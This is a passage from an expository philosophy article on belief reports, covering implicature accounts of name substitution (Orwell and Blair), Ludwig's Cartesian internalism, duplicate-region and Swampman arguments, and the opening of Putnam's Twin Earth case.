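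The argument also implies that people will tolerate an unfaithful name when a faithful one would not be understood. "Columbus thought that Cuba was in the Indies" doesn't suggest that Columbus would have accepted a Spanish translation of "Cuba is in the Indies". If the reporter had used Columbus's own name for the island, most hearers would not have known which island the report was about. Hearers realise that the need to be understood overrides the maxim of faithfulness.

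Speakers sometimes choose a name to suit the topic rather than to reflect how the believer thinks of the person named. Jungmann observes that we would normally say someone admires Lewis Carroll's stories but Charles Dodgson's logic, though both are the same man's work. So the choice of a name is fallible evidence of how the believer thinks, as we would expect if the connection is an implicature.

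#### What becomes of the variance problem

This account handles the variance problem well. Carla and Ana have different information about Orwell, but that can't make Carla's utterance of O false, because no one's information about him is part of its content. When Carla tells her reading group that everyone there believes that Orwell was English, her report is true only if each member has a belief about the same man, but they can think of him in different ways.

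The reporter still conveys something about how the believer thinks, but it need not be precise. Carla couldn't say which type of mental representation her report was about. If she only suggests the type, she doesn't need to be able to say which it is, because Grice counted indeterminacy among the normal features of implicatures. When Amelia says that she's on a diet, she could mean that she mustn't have cake or that she would rather not, and it doesn't matter to either speaker which she means.

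The implicature account also handles reports about Marie, who speaks only French. A reporter who says that Marie believes that London is pretty suggests that Marie would accept some suitable sentence in French. We can leave "suitable" vague, since the truth of the report doesn't depend on which sentences count.

#### Where Ludwig and Salmon disagree

Salmon and Ludwig disagree about what Ana believes. Salmon thinks she believes a proposition that has Orwell himself as a part, and he concludes that believing something *of* Orwell is just a special case of believing *that* something is so. Ludwig holds a Cartesian theory, on which the content of a thought never requires any contingent thing to exist besides the thinker and the thinker's parts. If "Orwell" contributes only Orwell to the that-clause, then on this theory the that-clause does not give the content of Ana's thought. A reporter who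 uses it is describing her thought by its connection with Orwell.

The implicature therefore conveys different things on the two views. Salmon can say that the that-clause fully specifies what Ana believes, and that the name suggests only how she takes it. On a theory like Ludwig's, Ana's thoughts about "Orwell" and "Blair" can differ in content, and the literal meaning of the report doesn't specify that content. The name would give the hearer only a clue to what Ana believes, which most people think a belief report is meant to state.

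### False, or merely misleading?

Spencer objects to the appeal to Grice because a false implicature does not usually lead people to call the remark itself false. If Amelia says that she's on a diet and then takes a large slice of cake, Benjamin may feel that she misled him, but he wouldn't say that her remark was false. People who hear Ana's story, by contrast, do say that B is false.

Schiffer had raised a related objection to Salmon. In some of Grice's examples, a speaker says something obviously false, and hearers look for something else the speaker might mean. If "Ana doesn't realise that Orwell is Blair" worked like this, people would have to recognise that the sentence was false before they could use it to convey something true, but they think the sentence is true.

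Salmon agrees that this would refute an explanation that accounts for people's belief that a sentence is true by their belief that it is false. His own explanation is that a speaker can use a true sentence to convey something stronger than its literal meaning, and everyone involved can mistake the stronger claim for the literal meaning. His example is "Jane became pregnant and she got married", which normally suggests that the pregnancy came first. On Grice's view, this order is not part of the meaning of "and", and listeners infer it from the maxim that speakers should be orderly. But some people who know that the wedding came first would reject the sentence as false.

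The example shows how a false implicature might lead people to call a true sentence false, but it has two weaknesses. First, Grice may be wrong about "and". Jungmann notes that both Recanati and Howard Wettstein have made this point against defenders of implicature. Second, it is fairly easy to talk people out of the mistake. Someone who agrees that Jane became pregnant and that she got married will probably see why the sentence could count as true. But Ben agrees that Orwell is Blair and that Ana believes that Orwell wrote the book, and he still rejects B.

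Salmon does not say that belief reports are exactly like "and". He suggests in a note that their implicatures are closer to what Grice called *generalized* or *conventional* implicatures. A form of words normally carries a generalized implicature without special help from the context, while a conventional implicature is attached to a particular word, as a contrast is to "though". Speakers could easily mistake either kind for part of what a sentence means.

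This makes Salmon's explanation easier to believe, but it has an awkward consequence for people like Ben. Ben accepts "Ana doesn't realise that Orwell is Blair" and rejects "Ana doesn't realise that Orwell is Orwell". Salmon thinks that these sentences have the same content and that ordinary speakers believe that content when they accept the first. This implies that Ben both believes and rejects one proposition about Ana, much as she both believes and rejects one about Orwell. Ana has an excuse because she takes Orwell for two people, but Ben knows that there is only one.

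Schiffer based an argument on this. He held that a fully rational person can believe something of an object under one way of thinking of it, and disbelieve the same thing of it under another, only if he takes these to be ways of thinking of two different objects. Ben doesn't make that mistake, yet he seems fully rational. Salmon has to say that a person can be in Ana's position about a proposition even when he is not confused about any of the things it concerns. Ben hasn't realized that his two sentences about Ana mean the same thing, and he could learn this only from a theory of meaning. This fits the rest of Salmon's view, but it implies that almost everybody has contradictory beliefs about what Ana believes.

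### Reports that nobody utters

Grice's theory is about conversation, but people also think about one another's beliefs in private. Speaks bases an objection on this. His first example is not about belief. After a party he says to his wife "Every bottle is empty", and she understands that he means the bottles in their apartment. One explanation is that his sentence is literally about every bottle in the universe, and she works out what he has in mind. But if his wife has gone to bed, he can say the same sentence to himself and mean the same thing by it, even though there is no audience to work out what he means.

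Could he be having a conversation with himself? On Grice's account, he would then mean the bottles in the apartment only because he thinks that he himself can work out what he must be assuming, and can see that he thinks so. Nobody needs such odd beliefs in order to think about some bottles. Speaks concludes that the explanation was wrong for the conversation too, since the same thing seems to be going on in both cases. He turns this into a general test:

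If someone can use sentence S in private thought to judge that p, then a conversational implicature cannot explain why people use S to convey that p.

A teacher who writes only "The student has excellent penmanship" in a letter of recommendation conveys that the student is a poor candidate. But the teacher can't reach that judgment just by thinking about the student's penmanship. He must already have made it, or he would have no reason to write only that.

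Belief reports fail the test. Ben may be too polite to mention Ana's ignorance and still think to himself, "Ana doesn't know that Orwell is Blair," and that judgment seems true to him. The other form of the puzzle also fails it. If Ana considered "Orwell is Blair" privately, it would still strike her as substantial and probably false.

The point about Ana is only a small problem for Salmon and Ludwig. Neither needs an implicature to explain her reaction, because Salmon can appeal to her two guises, and Ludwig to a difference in the content of her thoughts. The point about Ben is more serious, because his private judgment is about someone else's belief, and both need to explain why it seems true to him.

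A defender could reply that belief reports carry generalized implicatures. People might use these reports in conversation to convey how believers think, and get so used to doing this that the habit continues when they are alone. Speaks answers that a generalized implicature has to depend on the form of a sentence. He thinks one cannot tell what a speaker would implicate from the form "A believes that ... n ...", because some uses carry no such implicature and in others the implicature depends on the context.

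This answer is less convincing than the rest of his argument. The maxim of faithfulness does provide a rule based on form, which is to infer that the believer would accept the words of the that-clause or a translation of them. The rule has exceptions, such as the report about Columbus, but generalized implicatures allow exceptions because circumstances can cancel them. The answer still doesn't explain how a habit of drawing conclusions from other people's words could determine what Ben judges when he uses the words himself.

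Speaks allows that the difference between O and B may not be part of their meaning. People may use other principles to get from the literal meaning of a sentence to something richer, both when they talk and when they think. Salmon could appeal to such principles. As Speaks points out, Salmon's theory never depended on conversational implicature in particular. Ludwig's 1996 version does, so it would have to change.

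### Taking the suggestion back

A speaker can cancel the suggestion that the believer would use the name in the report, which seems at first to favour the implicature account. Jungmann quotes an example from Jon Barwise and John Perry: "Smith believes that Cicero was an orator, but only knows to call him 'Tully'." This is not contradictory, and Ben could likewise say "Ana believes that Blair wrote *Animal Farm*, but she only knows to call him 'Orwell'."

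This is weak evidence. Everyone agrees that a belief report can have a *de re* reading. Someone who thinks that B also has another reading, on which it is false, can say that the added words only show which reading Ben intends. Jungmann himself interprets the examples of cancelling this way. Spencer makes the broader point that an implication can be cancellable without being a conversational implicature.

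Jungmann then argues that reporters sometimes can't cancel the implication. In the example, neither Jones nor Smith knows that Cicero was Tully. Smith thinks that Tully was an orator and that Cicero was a general. Jones talks to Smith in a hurry, mixes the two up, and tells a third person that Smith believes that Cicero was an orator. When Smith hears of this and corrects him, Jones withdraws his report as false.

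On the implicature account, Jones's report was misleading but true, since Smith does believe of the man that he was an orator. But Jones can't distinguish what he said from what he suggested, because he doesn't know that Cicero was Tully. Jungmann contrasts this with "and", which can suggest that events happened in the order they are listed. A speaker who learns enough philosophy can recognize that this is only a suggestion and cancel it, but philosophy won't teach Jones that Cicero was Tully. We can never rule out that something we name has another name we haven't heard of, so only an omniscient reporter could be sure of being able to cancel every misleading suggestion.

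A fairly good reply is that an implicature is cancellable if someone could deny it without contradiction, whether or not a particular speaker can see why. Besides, Jones doesn't need to know the identity. He could say "Smith believes that Cicero was an orator, though perhaps he knows him by some other name." Jones would not say this, because he has no reason to, but it would cancel the suggestion.

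His case is a bigger problem for the other test. By Speaks's third condition, Jones implicates something only if he thinks his hearer can get from what he said to a further thought. But Jones has only one thought in mind, that Smith believes a certain thing about Cicero, and he thinks he has said it. The hearer, who may be just as ignorant, understands him the same way. Neither of them seems to do the reasoning that Grice described. Salmon can allow for this, because he expects speakers to mistake the suggestion for the content, but a strict follower of Grice has to explain how an inference can take place when neither of them would recognise its starting point.

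### Under "not" and "if"

So far, B has mostly stood alone as an assertion. People also deny it, and they use it as part of longer sentences:

- Ana does not believe that Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*.
- If Ana believes that Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*, she will look for it on the shelf with his name.

Suppose the library has put the book under "Orwell" and has a separate shelf for papers by Eric Blair. Both sentences then sound true. But if B is true, the first is false. The second is also false, because its "if" clause is true but Ana will look under "Orwell". People seem to treat what an assertion of B would suggest as part of what they are denying or supposing.

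Ordinary implicatures do not behave like this. "If Amelia is on a diet, she'll be hungry later" doesn't mean that she will be hungry later if she is on a diet *and refuses the cake*. We should expect this on Grice's account, since hearers ask why a speaker has asserted something, and the speaker doesn't assert the "if" clause.

Several philosophers have treated this as decisive. The Grice Club's *French Grice* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Mitchell Green describes Recanati and Robyn Carston's argument. Their premise is that only complete speech acts, such as assertions, generate implicatures. They conclude that an unasserted clause cannot generate one, and so anything that behaves as part of a clause under "if" or "not" isn't an implicature. By this standard, the way of thinking that people associate with B would belong to what the reporter says.

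Green's essay *Direct reference and implicature* (1998) examines the proposal that speakers confuse implicatures with semantic content. He also considers an Embedded Implicature Hypothesis, which is roughly that if people nearly always convey something extra by asserting a sentence, hearers may include that extra content when they interpret a longer sentence containing the original. Green notes that Grice suggested some such principle might hold.

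Salmon's comparison with "and" applies here too. "If Jane got married and became pregnant, her grandmother will be delighted" can sound true when the same sentence with the two events in the other order sounds false, so the order of events seems to matter under "if" as well. Anyone who thinks the order is an implicature must already accept that some implicatures can affect longer sentences in this way, and anyone who thinks it isn't will reject Salmon's comparison from the start. Either way, "if" sentences are no more of a problem for an implicature account of belief reports than for one of "and".

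But even if implicatures can do this, the derivation from the maxim of faithfulness has to change. It relied on Carla's asking why Ben chose the name "Blair" to describe what Ana believes. When Ben says that Ana does *not* believe that Blair wrote the book, Carla must instead infer that he expects Ana not to accept the sentence "Blair wrote the book." She could do so by supposing that Ben is objecting to a report that someone might have made, as when one says "She didn't get married and become pregnant, she became pregnant and got married." This works when somebody has just uttered B, but it is less plausible when Ben is describing Ana to someone who has never thought about the question.

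### Names that resist swapping without "believes"

According to all the theories so far, the trouble comes from belief reports. In 1997, the philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out sentences that mention nobody's beliefs but seem to cause the same trouble. One of her examples is "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out." In the Superman story, this could well be true. If we swap the names, it sounds false, though the same man went in and came out. We might also say that Eric Blair resigned from the police in Burma and that George Orwell became famous, but it would sound odd to swap the names.

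These simple sentences are awkward for Frege because they contain no verb like "believes" that could change what the names refer to. They are also awkward for theories on which reporters refer to the believer's mental representations, since the sentences mention no believer. One could say that names sometimes stand for a person in a certain role or costume, so that "Superman" refers to the man only while he is wearing the cape. But the same idea might then explain Ana's case, which would remove much of the reason for treating belief reports specially.

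If instead we say that the swapped sentence about the phone booth is true, we have to admit that people who know all the relevant facts can be wrong about whether swapping two names changes a truth value. Salmon says the same about B. Largely because of Saul's work, Heck seems to have conceded that our judgments about the truth of belief reports are not enough to refute the view that names contribute only their bearers, and has looked for an argument that doesn't rely on those judgments.

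However, Saul's examples do not help every version of the implicature account. The maxim of faithfulness is about respecting a believer's point of view, so it can't explain why we care about the order of the names in "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out". A defender could appeal to a broader maxim, such as choosing the name that goes with the role a person is playing at the time, as we do with Lewis Carroll and Charles Dodgson. The speaker would then suggest that the man went in wearing a suit and came out wearing a cape. But someone watching the booth alone could think the same thing, and reject the thought with the names reversed, even though they have no one to cooperate with.

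## The Cartesian theory of thought content

Ludwig's appeal to implicature fits his view of belief, on which Ana thinks of Orwell only as someone who stands in some relation to her. Philosophers call such theories Cartesian after René Descartes, who found that even if a demon were deceiving him about everything outside his mind, he could still be sure of his own thoughts and existence. On the Cartesian theory, Ana could have had thoughts with the same contents even if Orwell and his books had never existed.

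### What the theory denies

Ludwig (1996), in *Duplicating Thoughts*, gives a definition that makes the theory exact. Slightly reworded, it reads:

A property P is relational if and only if, necessarily, whenever something x has P, there is also a contingent thing that is neither x nor a part of x.

A contingent thing is one that might not have existed. Being married is a relational property because it requires a spouse, but having a heart is not, because the heart is part of the person. Numbers, if they exist, exist necessarily, so thinking about the number 2 doesn't count as relational either.

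Ludwig calls a view externalist if it makes the contents of a person's thoughts depend at least partly on relational properties, and internalist if it denies this. Applied to the property of having a thought with a certain content, the denial amounts to this:

For any thought content, someone could have a thought with that content even if no contingent thing existed except the thinker and the thinker's parts.

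The Cartesian theory is stronger than the claim that Ana's thoughts don't require Orwell in particular. It would be false if she could think about water only in a world that contained at least some water somewhere. The theory does allow her thoughts to have outside causes. It requires only that she could have had the same thoughts without those causes, where "could" means conceptual possibility. Ludwig notes elsewhere that our reactions to thought experiments are evidence only for this kind of possibility.

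The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* instead defines internalism as the view that contents depend only on properties of our bodies, such as our brains. Ludwig's definition doesn't mention bodies, so his internalist need not hold that people with identical brains think alike. Oddly, if a person is an immaterial mind, the view that her thoughts could not exist without a brain would count as externalist under his definition, because her brain is not part of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content*, Gertler argued in 2012 that no way of separating internal from external properties sorts the familiar theories correctly, and that philosophers should turn to better-defined questions. Whether thought contents meet the condition stated above is at least a fairly well-defined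 question.

### Three demands on content

In *Direct Reference in Thought and Speech*, the 1993 paper, Ludwig begins from three things we want to say about the contents of our thoughts:

- *Self-knowledge*: a person knows the contents of her own thoughts in a way that nobody else can.
- *Behaviour*: where there is no difference in content there is no difference in behaviour, and where there is a difference in content there is at least a potential difference in behaviour.
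- *Truth*: the contents of a person's thoughts determine the conditions under which they are true.

Suppose Orwell himself is part of the content of Ana's belief that he wrote *Animal Farm*. Then her self-knowledge is hard to explain. If a publisher had invented Orwell, there would have been no man to be part of the content, and Ana would have had no belief with truth conditions, but she would not have noticed the difference. She would need to consult the records to find out whether she was thinking anything true or false. Her behaviour is also hard to explain. If Orwell were alive, Ana might buy a ticket for a talk by "Orwell" but not for one by "Blair", even though the two announcements would have the same content.

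We could try to keep both by leaving the man out of the content, but then Truth is at risk. The content may then be only a name and a few memories, which may not determine who has to have written the book for her belief to be true.

According to *Self-knowledge failures and first person authority* (2002), Davidson and the American philosopher Tyler Burge claimed that externalism does not stop ordinary people from knowing what they think. Externalists usually reason that whatever fixes the content of Ana's belief also fixes the content of her thought about that belief, so the two contents can't differ. The paper objects that on these accounts no ordinary person could fail to know her own mind, though we sometimes say, apparently truly, that someone has. Ludwig has a different worry, which the externalists' reasoning doesn't address. Ana may be unable to mistake one of her thoughts for another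 and still be unable to tell, without looking outside herself, that she has a thought with truth conditions.

Jerry Fodor gives a well-known defence of something like Behaviour. He calls every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain coin of his lies heads up, and a T-particle while it lies tails up. He can turn all H-particles into T-particles by turning over the coin, but a physics that used these terms in its explanations would be "mad", because the difference does not affect what a particle can cause. If Ana's surroundings are like the coin, psychologists should ignore them too. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* denies that this argument settles how psychologists should classify mental states. The analogy is doubtful, because Ana's surroundings have much more to do with her than the coin has to do with a distant particle. But the example of the ticket does not depend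 on this analogy.

### The argument from duplicate regions

It would be simplest to keep objects out of thoughts altogether and let content do all the work. Ludwig argues that this is impossible.

By a "thought" he means a psychological state of a particular person, and by its "content" a type to which that state belongs. Someone else could always have a thought of the same type, because he never specifies a type by mentioning an object. On what he calls a pure Fregean theory, the content of a thought T settles its truth conditions p:

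F(T, C) = p

On a direct reference theory, some thoughts need a further ingredient X, such as the context in which the thought occurs:

F(T, C, X) = p

His argument for X has four premises:

1. The universe could contain two or more regions that are exactly alike in every quality.
2. We do not know that it doesn't.
3. We can refer to particular things in space and time.
4. We know that we can.

Ludwig supports the possibility of duplicate regions by describing several ways the universe might be. In one, which he takes from Nietzsche, time is infinite and history repeats exactly. In another, the universe repeatedly collapses and explodes, and every cycle is the same. Or an infinite space might contain exact copies of our surroundings, too far away to affect us. Nobody has ruled all of these out. To support the claim that we refer to particular things, he holds up his hand and thinks about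 it. He says that, scepticism aside, no one would deny that he knows he is thinking about one particular hand.

Suppose Ana's region has a duplicate. Ana looks at a cup and thinks that it is empty, and an exactly similar woman in the duplicate region looks at an exactly similar cup.

1. The regions are alike in every quality, so the women's thoughts have the same content.
2. If content alone determined which cup a thought was about, both women would be thinking about the same cup.
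3. But each of them is thinking about the cup in her own region.
4. So content alone does not determine which cup either of them is thinking about.

More detail would not help Ana single out her cup. She can add that it is blue, has a chipped rim and stands on a table in a café in Leeds, but a duplicate cup in a duplicate Leeds fits the same description. The argument does not apply to thoughts about numbers, because nothing duplicates the positive square root of 4. Openshaw mentions an earlier thought experiment of this kind, published by P. F. Strawson in 1959. It suggests that people in a duplicated world could have no thoughts whose truth depended on their own region alone unless they had thoughts directly about particular things.

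So far, the argument applies only to a universe with duplicate regions. Ludwig extends it to ours by appealing to what we know. If content alone fixed reference, we could refer to particular things only if there were no duplicate regions. Since we know that we do refer to particular things, we could then conclude, by reasoning alone, that no distant region is exactly like this one. But we don't know that, so content alone does not fix reference.

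### What the argument assumes about knowledge

That last step relies on the principle that knowledge is closed under known entailment: if someone knows that p, and knows that p entails q, then she knows that q. Many philosophers accept this principle, but some, including Fred Dretske, reject it. In his example, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is one. It follows that the animal isn't a mule painted with stripes, but Dretske denied that the visitor knows this, because he has done nothing to rule out a painted mule. A follower of Frege could likewise say that Ana knows she is thinking about one particular cup without knowing that the universe contains no duplicate of it.

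*Externalism, architecturalism, and epistemic warrant* (1998) discusses how first-person knowledge of our thoughts, together with a philosophical argument for externalism, seems to yield knowledge of empirical facts that no one has investigated. Ludwig uses a similar result against pure Fregean theories, and he rejects the philosophical premise because the result is absurd. But one might instead deny that knowing the premises gives us knowledge of the conclusion.

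The argument has another gap even if we accept the closure principle. To infer that there are no duplicates, we would have to *know* that content alone fixes reference, and its being true wouldn't be enough. Ludwig's premises therefore imply that nobody knows the pure Fregean theory to be true, but they don't imply that it is false. This is still a problem for the theory's defenders, who think they can establish it by philosophical reflection.

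A simpler version of the argument avoids both problems by leaving knowledge out. A pure Fregean theory is meant as an account of what thinking about a thing consists in, so it should hold in any possible universe. In a universe with duplicate regions, Ana and her double would surely each still be thinking about her own cup. If that is possible, the theory is false, whatever we know about the actual universe. It is hard to believe that the two women would fail to think about their cups, since a distant copy of Leeds would make no difference to anything Ana does or experiences.

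### The self as a fixed point

We would naturally say that Ana is thinking about the cup in front of *her*. Ludwig generalises this into the theory that each of us refers directly only to ourselves at a particular time, and to everything else by its relation to us at that time.

He argues that referring to oneself in this way is enough. Ana can use her location and the present moment as the origin of a coordinate system, and so pick out things in her own region that no general description would distinguish from their duplicates. She needs the time as well as the place because history might repeat itself exactly. In practice, he adds, people often pick things out by their causal relations to them, as when someone thinks of a man as the one she met on a certain day.

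Ludwig also argues that we must be able to refer directly to ourselves. Suppose someone could refer directly to some other object but not to herself. She would have to think of herself by a description, such as the person standing to the left of that object. But she could fail to realise that she was that person, as Perry failed to realise that he was the shopper spilling sugar. To recognise herself as the person described, she would need another way of thinking of herself, and then she could refer to herself directly after all. Ludwig starts from the assumption that people who could not refer to themselves could not refer to anything. He calls his reason for this assumption "fairly obscure" and doesn't defend it further.

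This theory handles Ana's puzzle well. She might think of Orwell as the man whose name was on the cover of a novel she read, and of Blair as the policeman in a book she read about Burma. These are different contents, and neither has the man himself as a part. The theory can also handle Kripke's Peter, who wrongly believes that there are two men called Paderewski. He may have the same general information about each, but he can think of one as the man people were talking about when he first heard the name, and of the other as the man they were talking about later. If Peter forgets those occasions but still believes there are two men, he will need something else to distinguish them, perhaps a reference to his own memories.

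The theory makes the variance problem worse for thoughts but less serious for words. If everyone thinks of Orwell through his relation to themselves, no two people think of him in quite the same way. Ludwig thinks this is why a public name contributes only its bearer. Suppose he starts calling someone "The Rat" in the middle of a conversation. His listeners need only identify the same person. They may use different clues to do so, and none of these clues becomes part of the name's meaning.

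### Content and truth-conditional content

Ana and her double can now have thoughts with the same content and different truth conditions:

| Thinker | Content of the thought | The thought is true if and only if |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | *the cup in front of me now is empty* | the cup in front of Ana at that time is empty |
| Ana's double | *the cup in front of me now is empty* | the cup in front of the double at that time is empty |

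Ludwig therefore introduces a second notion, the *truth-conditional content* of a thought, which is the set of the thought's intrinsic properties that determines its truth conditions. We have to mention a particular person to state this content for a thought about oneself. Because Ana thinks about every other thing in space and time through herself, the truth-conditional content of all those thoughts also includes her. Ludwig says this notion corresponds to what Kaplan calls content, while the content that Ana and her double share is closer to Kaplan's character.

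Truth-conditional content satisfies Truth by definition. It satisfies Self-knowledge because the only particular thing it includes is the thinker, who cannot doubt her own existence. If Ana is hallucinating and there is no cup, her thought still has truth conditions, and she can know what they are.

It is less clear that the theory satisfies Behaviour. Ana and her double have thoughts with different truth-conditional contents, but they make the same movements. One could say that their behaviour differs because Ana raises Ana's arm and the double raises the double's. But then an externalist can say that reaching for one cup is different behaviour from reaching for another, and Behaviour no longer gives us a reason to keep cups out of contents.

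The new notion qualifies the internalist view without abandoning it. A thought that requires only Ana's existence is not relational by Ludwig's definition, because Ana is not outside herself. But people who are alike in every quality can now have thoughts with different truth conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the classic arguments for externalism as comparing physically identical people and claiming that one has a thought the other lacks. By that test, even "I am tired" could count in favour of externalism. Whether Ludwig's theory is purely internal therefore depends on whether the test is what else must exist for Ana to have her thought, or whether a perfect copy of her would have it too.

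### Is reference to oneself explained?

Ludwig does not explain how we refer directly to ourselves, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask for an explanation. If Ana referred to herself through some content that picked her out, or through her relation to something else, her reference would be indirect. He grants that a thought about oneself can never lack an object, because every thought has a thinker. But he thinks this doesn't explain how we refer to ourselves, just as a similar remark wouldn't explain how a sentence can refer to itself. In his view, we should accept direct reference to the self because of what it explains.

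Ludwig gives the same account of our knowledge that we refer to ourselves. Bertrand Russell thought of acquaintance as a kind of awareness of an object, but for Ludwig, acquaintance with oneself is knowledge *that* one is referring to oneself, which one neither infers nor bases on evidence.

Howell (2006), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Reference*, objects to taking self-reference as primitive when another analysis may be available. He offers a descriptive account that starts from awareness of one's own sensations, so that Ana might think of herself as, roughly, the one who has *these*. Ludwig had considered a similar idea, that one refers directly to a thought and then to oneself as the person whose thought it is. He objected that this would not settle whether the person referring is the person who has the thought. The objection is weaker against Howell's account, because Ana seems to be aware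 of her own sensations in a way that she could not be aware of anyone else's.

Ludwig is also too quick to conclude that any explanation would make the reference indirect. We can explain what makes Ana the object of her thought without claiming that she has the explanation in mind. For example, a speaker can follow Kaplan's rule for "I" without thinking of herself as the speaker. A similar rule for thoughts would explain why Ana and her double refer to different people, but not how each knows she is referring to herself.

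Even if direct reference to the self is a basic fact about us, it reveals little about what the self is. In *Fission, First Person Thought, and Subject-Body Dualism*, Ludwig considers an imagined case in which one person splits into two. Whether the original person is identical with one of the successors seems an open question, but he argues that what is really possible depends on the actual nature of the self that first-person thought refers to.

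### Why not refer directly to what we see?

If a rule can connect a thought to the person who has it, another rule could connect a thought to the thing its thinker is looking at. Ana's thought would then be about one cup and her double's about another because they are looking at different cups. The argument from duplicate regions shows that something besides shareable content helps to fix reference, but that something could equally be a perceptual relation or the self.

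Perception seems to let us think about particular things. In *Particular Thoughts & Singular Thought*, Martin describes looking at a duck. The viewer seems to be presented with *this thing*, and so to be in a position to judge that *that* is a duck, rather than just learning that there is at least one duck nearby. Nothing in this description suggests that viewers first have to think about themselves.

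Ludwig gives two reasons for allowing direct reference only to the self. First, if direct reference to the self is enough to explain how we refer to everything else, then by Occam's razor we shouldn't posit any other direct reference. Second, we can doubt the existence of anything outside us, so direct reference to a duck would bring back the problem with Self-knowledge.

The appeal to Occam's razor works only if direct reference to the self is enough, and it may not be, because a coordinate system needs directions as well as an origin. Imagine a creature whose body and surroundings are perfectly symmetrical, with an identical lamp on either side of it. It could surely attend to one lamp and think "That one is flickering", although both lamps would stand in the same relations to it. Thinking of it as "the lamp on my left" would not help unless the creature could tell which side was its left.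 Ludwig could allow the creature to refer directly to one of its visual experiences and think of the lamp as the cause of that experience. This would preserve the Cartesian theory, since the experience belongs to the thinker, but he would have to give up the claim that we refer directly only to ourselves.

A second difficulty comes from Ludwig's own discussion of the word "that". He denies that it means "what I am now designating", because "That is an apple" could be true even if nobody were designating anything. Ana can likewise suppose that the duck in front of her would have been there if she had never been born. It seems that her thought about the duck could be true even if she didn't exist, but on his theory its truth-conditional content includes her. He could reply that Ana picks out the duck by its relation to her in the actual world, and then considers how things might have been with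 it. That seems reasonable, but it makes the thought more complicated than the sentence "That duck would still have been there".

His argument about doubt is stronger. If Ana is hallucinating, a theory on which she refers directly to what she sees implies that she either lacks the kind of thought she seems to have or has one with no truth conditions. People who find this acceptable don't need the Cartesian theory of perceptual thought, but anyone who thinks Ana must be able to tell by reflection whether she is having a thought that can be true or false has a good reason to accept it.

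### What a physical duplicate would think

*Duplicating Thoughts* approaches the theory through a different kind of copy. Ludwig supposes that a physical duplicate of him, which he calls Duped, comes into existence by chance just as he finishes writing a sentence. Duped matches him down to the subatomic particles. But it is only a physical copy and has no history, whereas Ana's double in the distant region is like her in every respect and has a history like hers.

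On no view would Duped share all of Ludwig's thoughts, because when it thought "I am tired", it would be thinking about itself. Setting such thoughts aside, what it would think depends on what fixes the contents of thoughts:

| What fixes thought content | Would Duped share Ludwig's thoughts? | Would it have any thoughts? |
|---|---|---|
| Past causal contact with things | No | No |
| How one's community uses words | Not if it were in another community, or none | Yes |
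| One's dispositions and present surroundings | Only if its surroundings were similar | Presumably |
| One's own physical state | Yes | Yes |

Internalism is only the claim that contents are not relational, so it doesn't settle whether Duped would think. The answers in the bottom row also require the claim that a person's physical state determines her thoughts.

Many of Duped's names would also refer to nothing. Ludwig can think of someone as "the man I met last Friday in my office", but Duped wasn't there last Friday to meet anyone.

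Davidson had discussed a similar creature, the Swampman, and concluded that it would have no thoughts. Ludwig agrees with him that the Swampman could not recognise anyone or remember anything from before it came into being. But Davidson also says that it could not mean *house* by "house", since it never learned the word in a suitable setting. Ludwig replies that forgetting where your house is doesn't stop you from meaning something by the word. And if learning a word just causes us to be disposed to use it in certain ways, the Swampman has those dispositions too. Ludwig finds that our intuitions don't settle whether it thinks.

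He then asks us to imagine that *we* are Duped. If he were Duped, he would have no parents, friends or colleagues, and no one would have invited him to write the paper he believed he was writing. He would find it incredible that he was wrong about all this. Yet the supposition seems coherent, and he can work out in some detail which of his beliefs would be false. He concludes that a being with almost no history could have thoughts.

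Externalists may suspect that Ludwig is imagining his own thoughts in Duped's body. Ludwig replies that he is imagining his thoughts staying as they seem to him while his past turns out to be different, and that we would notice any obvious incoherence in this. His reply puts the burden of proof on externalists but doesn't refute them. If past contact with things gives our words their meanings, a being without a past might only seem to have the thoughts Ludwig describes, and imagining how things would seem to it wouldn't show whether it had them.

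Two other reasons for externalism are weaker. Externalism might let us explain thoughts in terms that natural science could accept. It might also answer scepticism, because if the contents of our thoughts depend on what the world is like, we can't be wrong about most of it. Ludwig admits that both features are attractive, but he thinks we can't know whether thoughts fit into nature, or whether scepticism is false, until we have settled whether the contents of thoughts depend on the world. Arguing for externalism from either claim would therefore assume what needs proof.

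He uses the term *Cartesian thoughts* for the attitudes we would still have if we lost all our history and relations. He takes them to be psychologically fundamental because we can know that we have them without investigating our surroundings, and because we rely on them when we decide what to do. This claim is more modest than the Cartesian theory stated at the start of this discussion. He allows that some beliefs also have relational contents if the arguments from the meanings of words are sound, and he insists only that not all of them do. He also does not conclude that Duped would think, because he considers it an empirical question whether copying a body also copies its thoughts.

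If a physical duplicate of Ana did have thoughts, it would accept "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*" and reject "Eric Blair wrote *Animal Farm*", as she does, and Cartesian thoughts like hers would explain why. But the duplicate has never read a novel, and nobody has mentioned Orwell to it. On Ludwig's account of how we fix what names refer to, its "Orwell" and "Blair" would probably refer to no one. Neither O nor B would then describe it correctly, although it could still have everything that explains Ana's choice between the two sentences.

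## Whether that-clauses reveal what a person thinks

Ana believes that Orwell wrote *Animal Farm*, but we could not truly say this of her physical duplicate. Whether the duplicate therefore lacks one of her thoughts depends on a principle that takes us from belief reports to thought contents. The principle has two halves:

- *Match*: if reports with the same that-clause are true of two people, they have beliefs with the same content.
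- *Mismatch*: if a report with a certain that-clause is true of one person and false of another, the first has a belief with a content that the second does not believe.

The best-known arguments for externalism rely on Mismatch. Philosophers describe two people who are alike on the inside, say that a certain report is true of only one of them, and conclude that the two have different thoughts. A defender of the Cartesian theory has to reject either Mismatch or the claim that the report is true of only one of them.

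### Twin Earth

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ instead of H₂O. People there speak English and call XYZ "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knows enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. Oscar₁ on Earth and his counterpart Oscar₂ on Twin Earth may have the same feelings and inner monologue, but Oscar₁'s word "water" applies to H₂O and Oscar₂'s applies to XYZ.

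Putnam argues that an Earth speaker who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would have been wrong, even though nobody could then distinguish the two liquids and correct him. On his account, when people point to a glass and say "This is called water", they mean the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff their community calls "water". Finding out what is the same liquid may take a long investigation.

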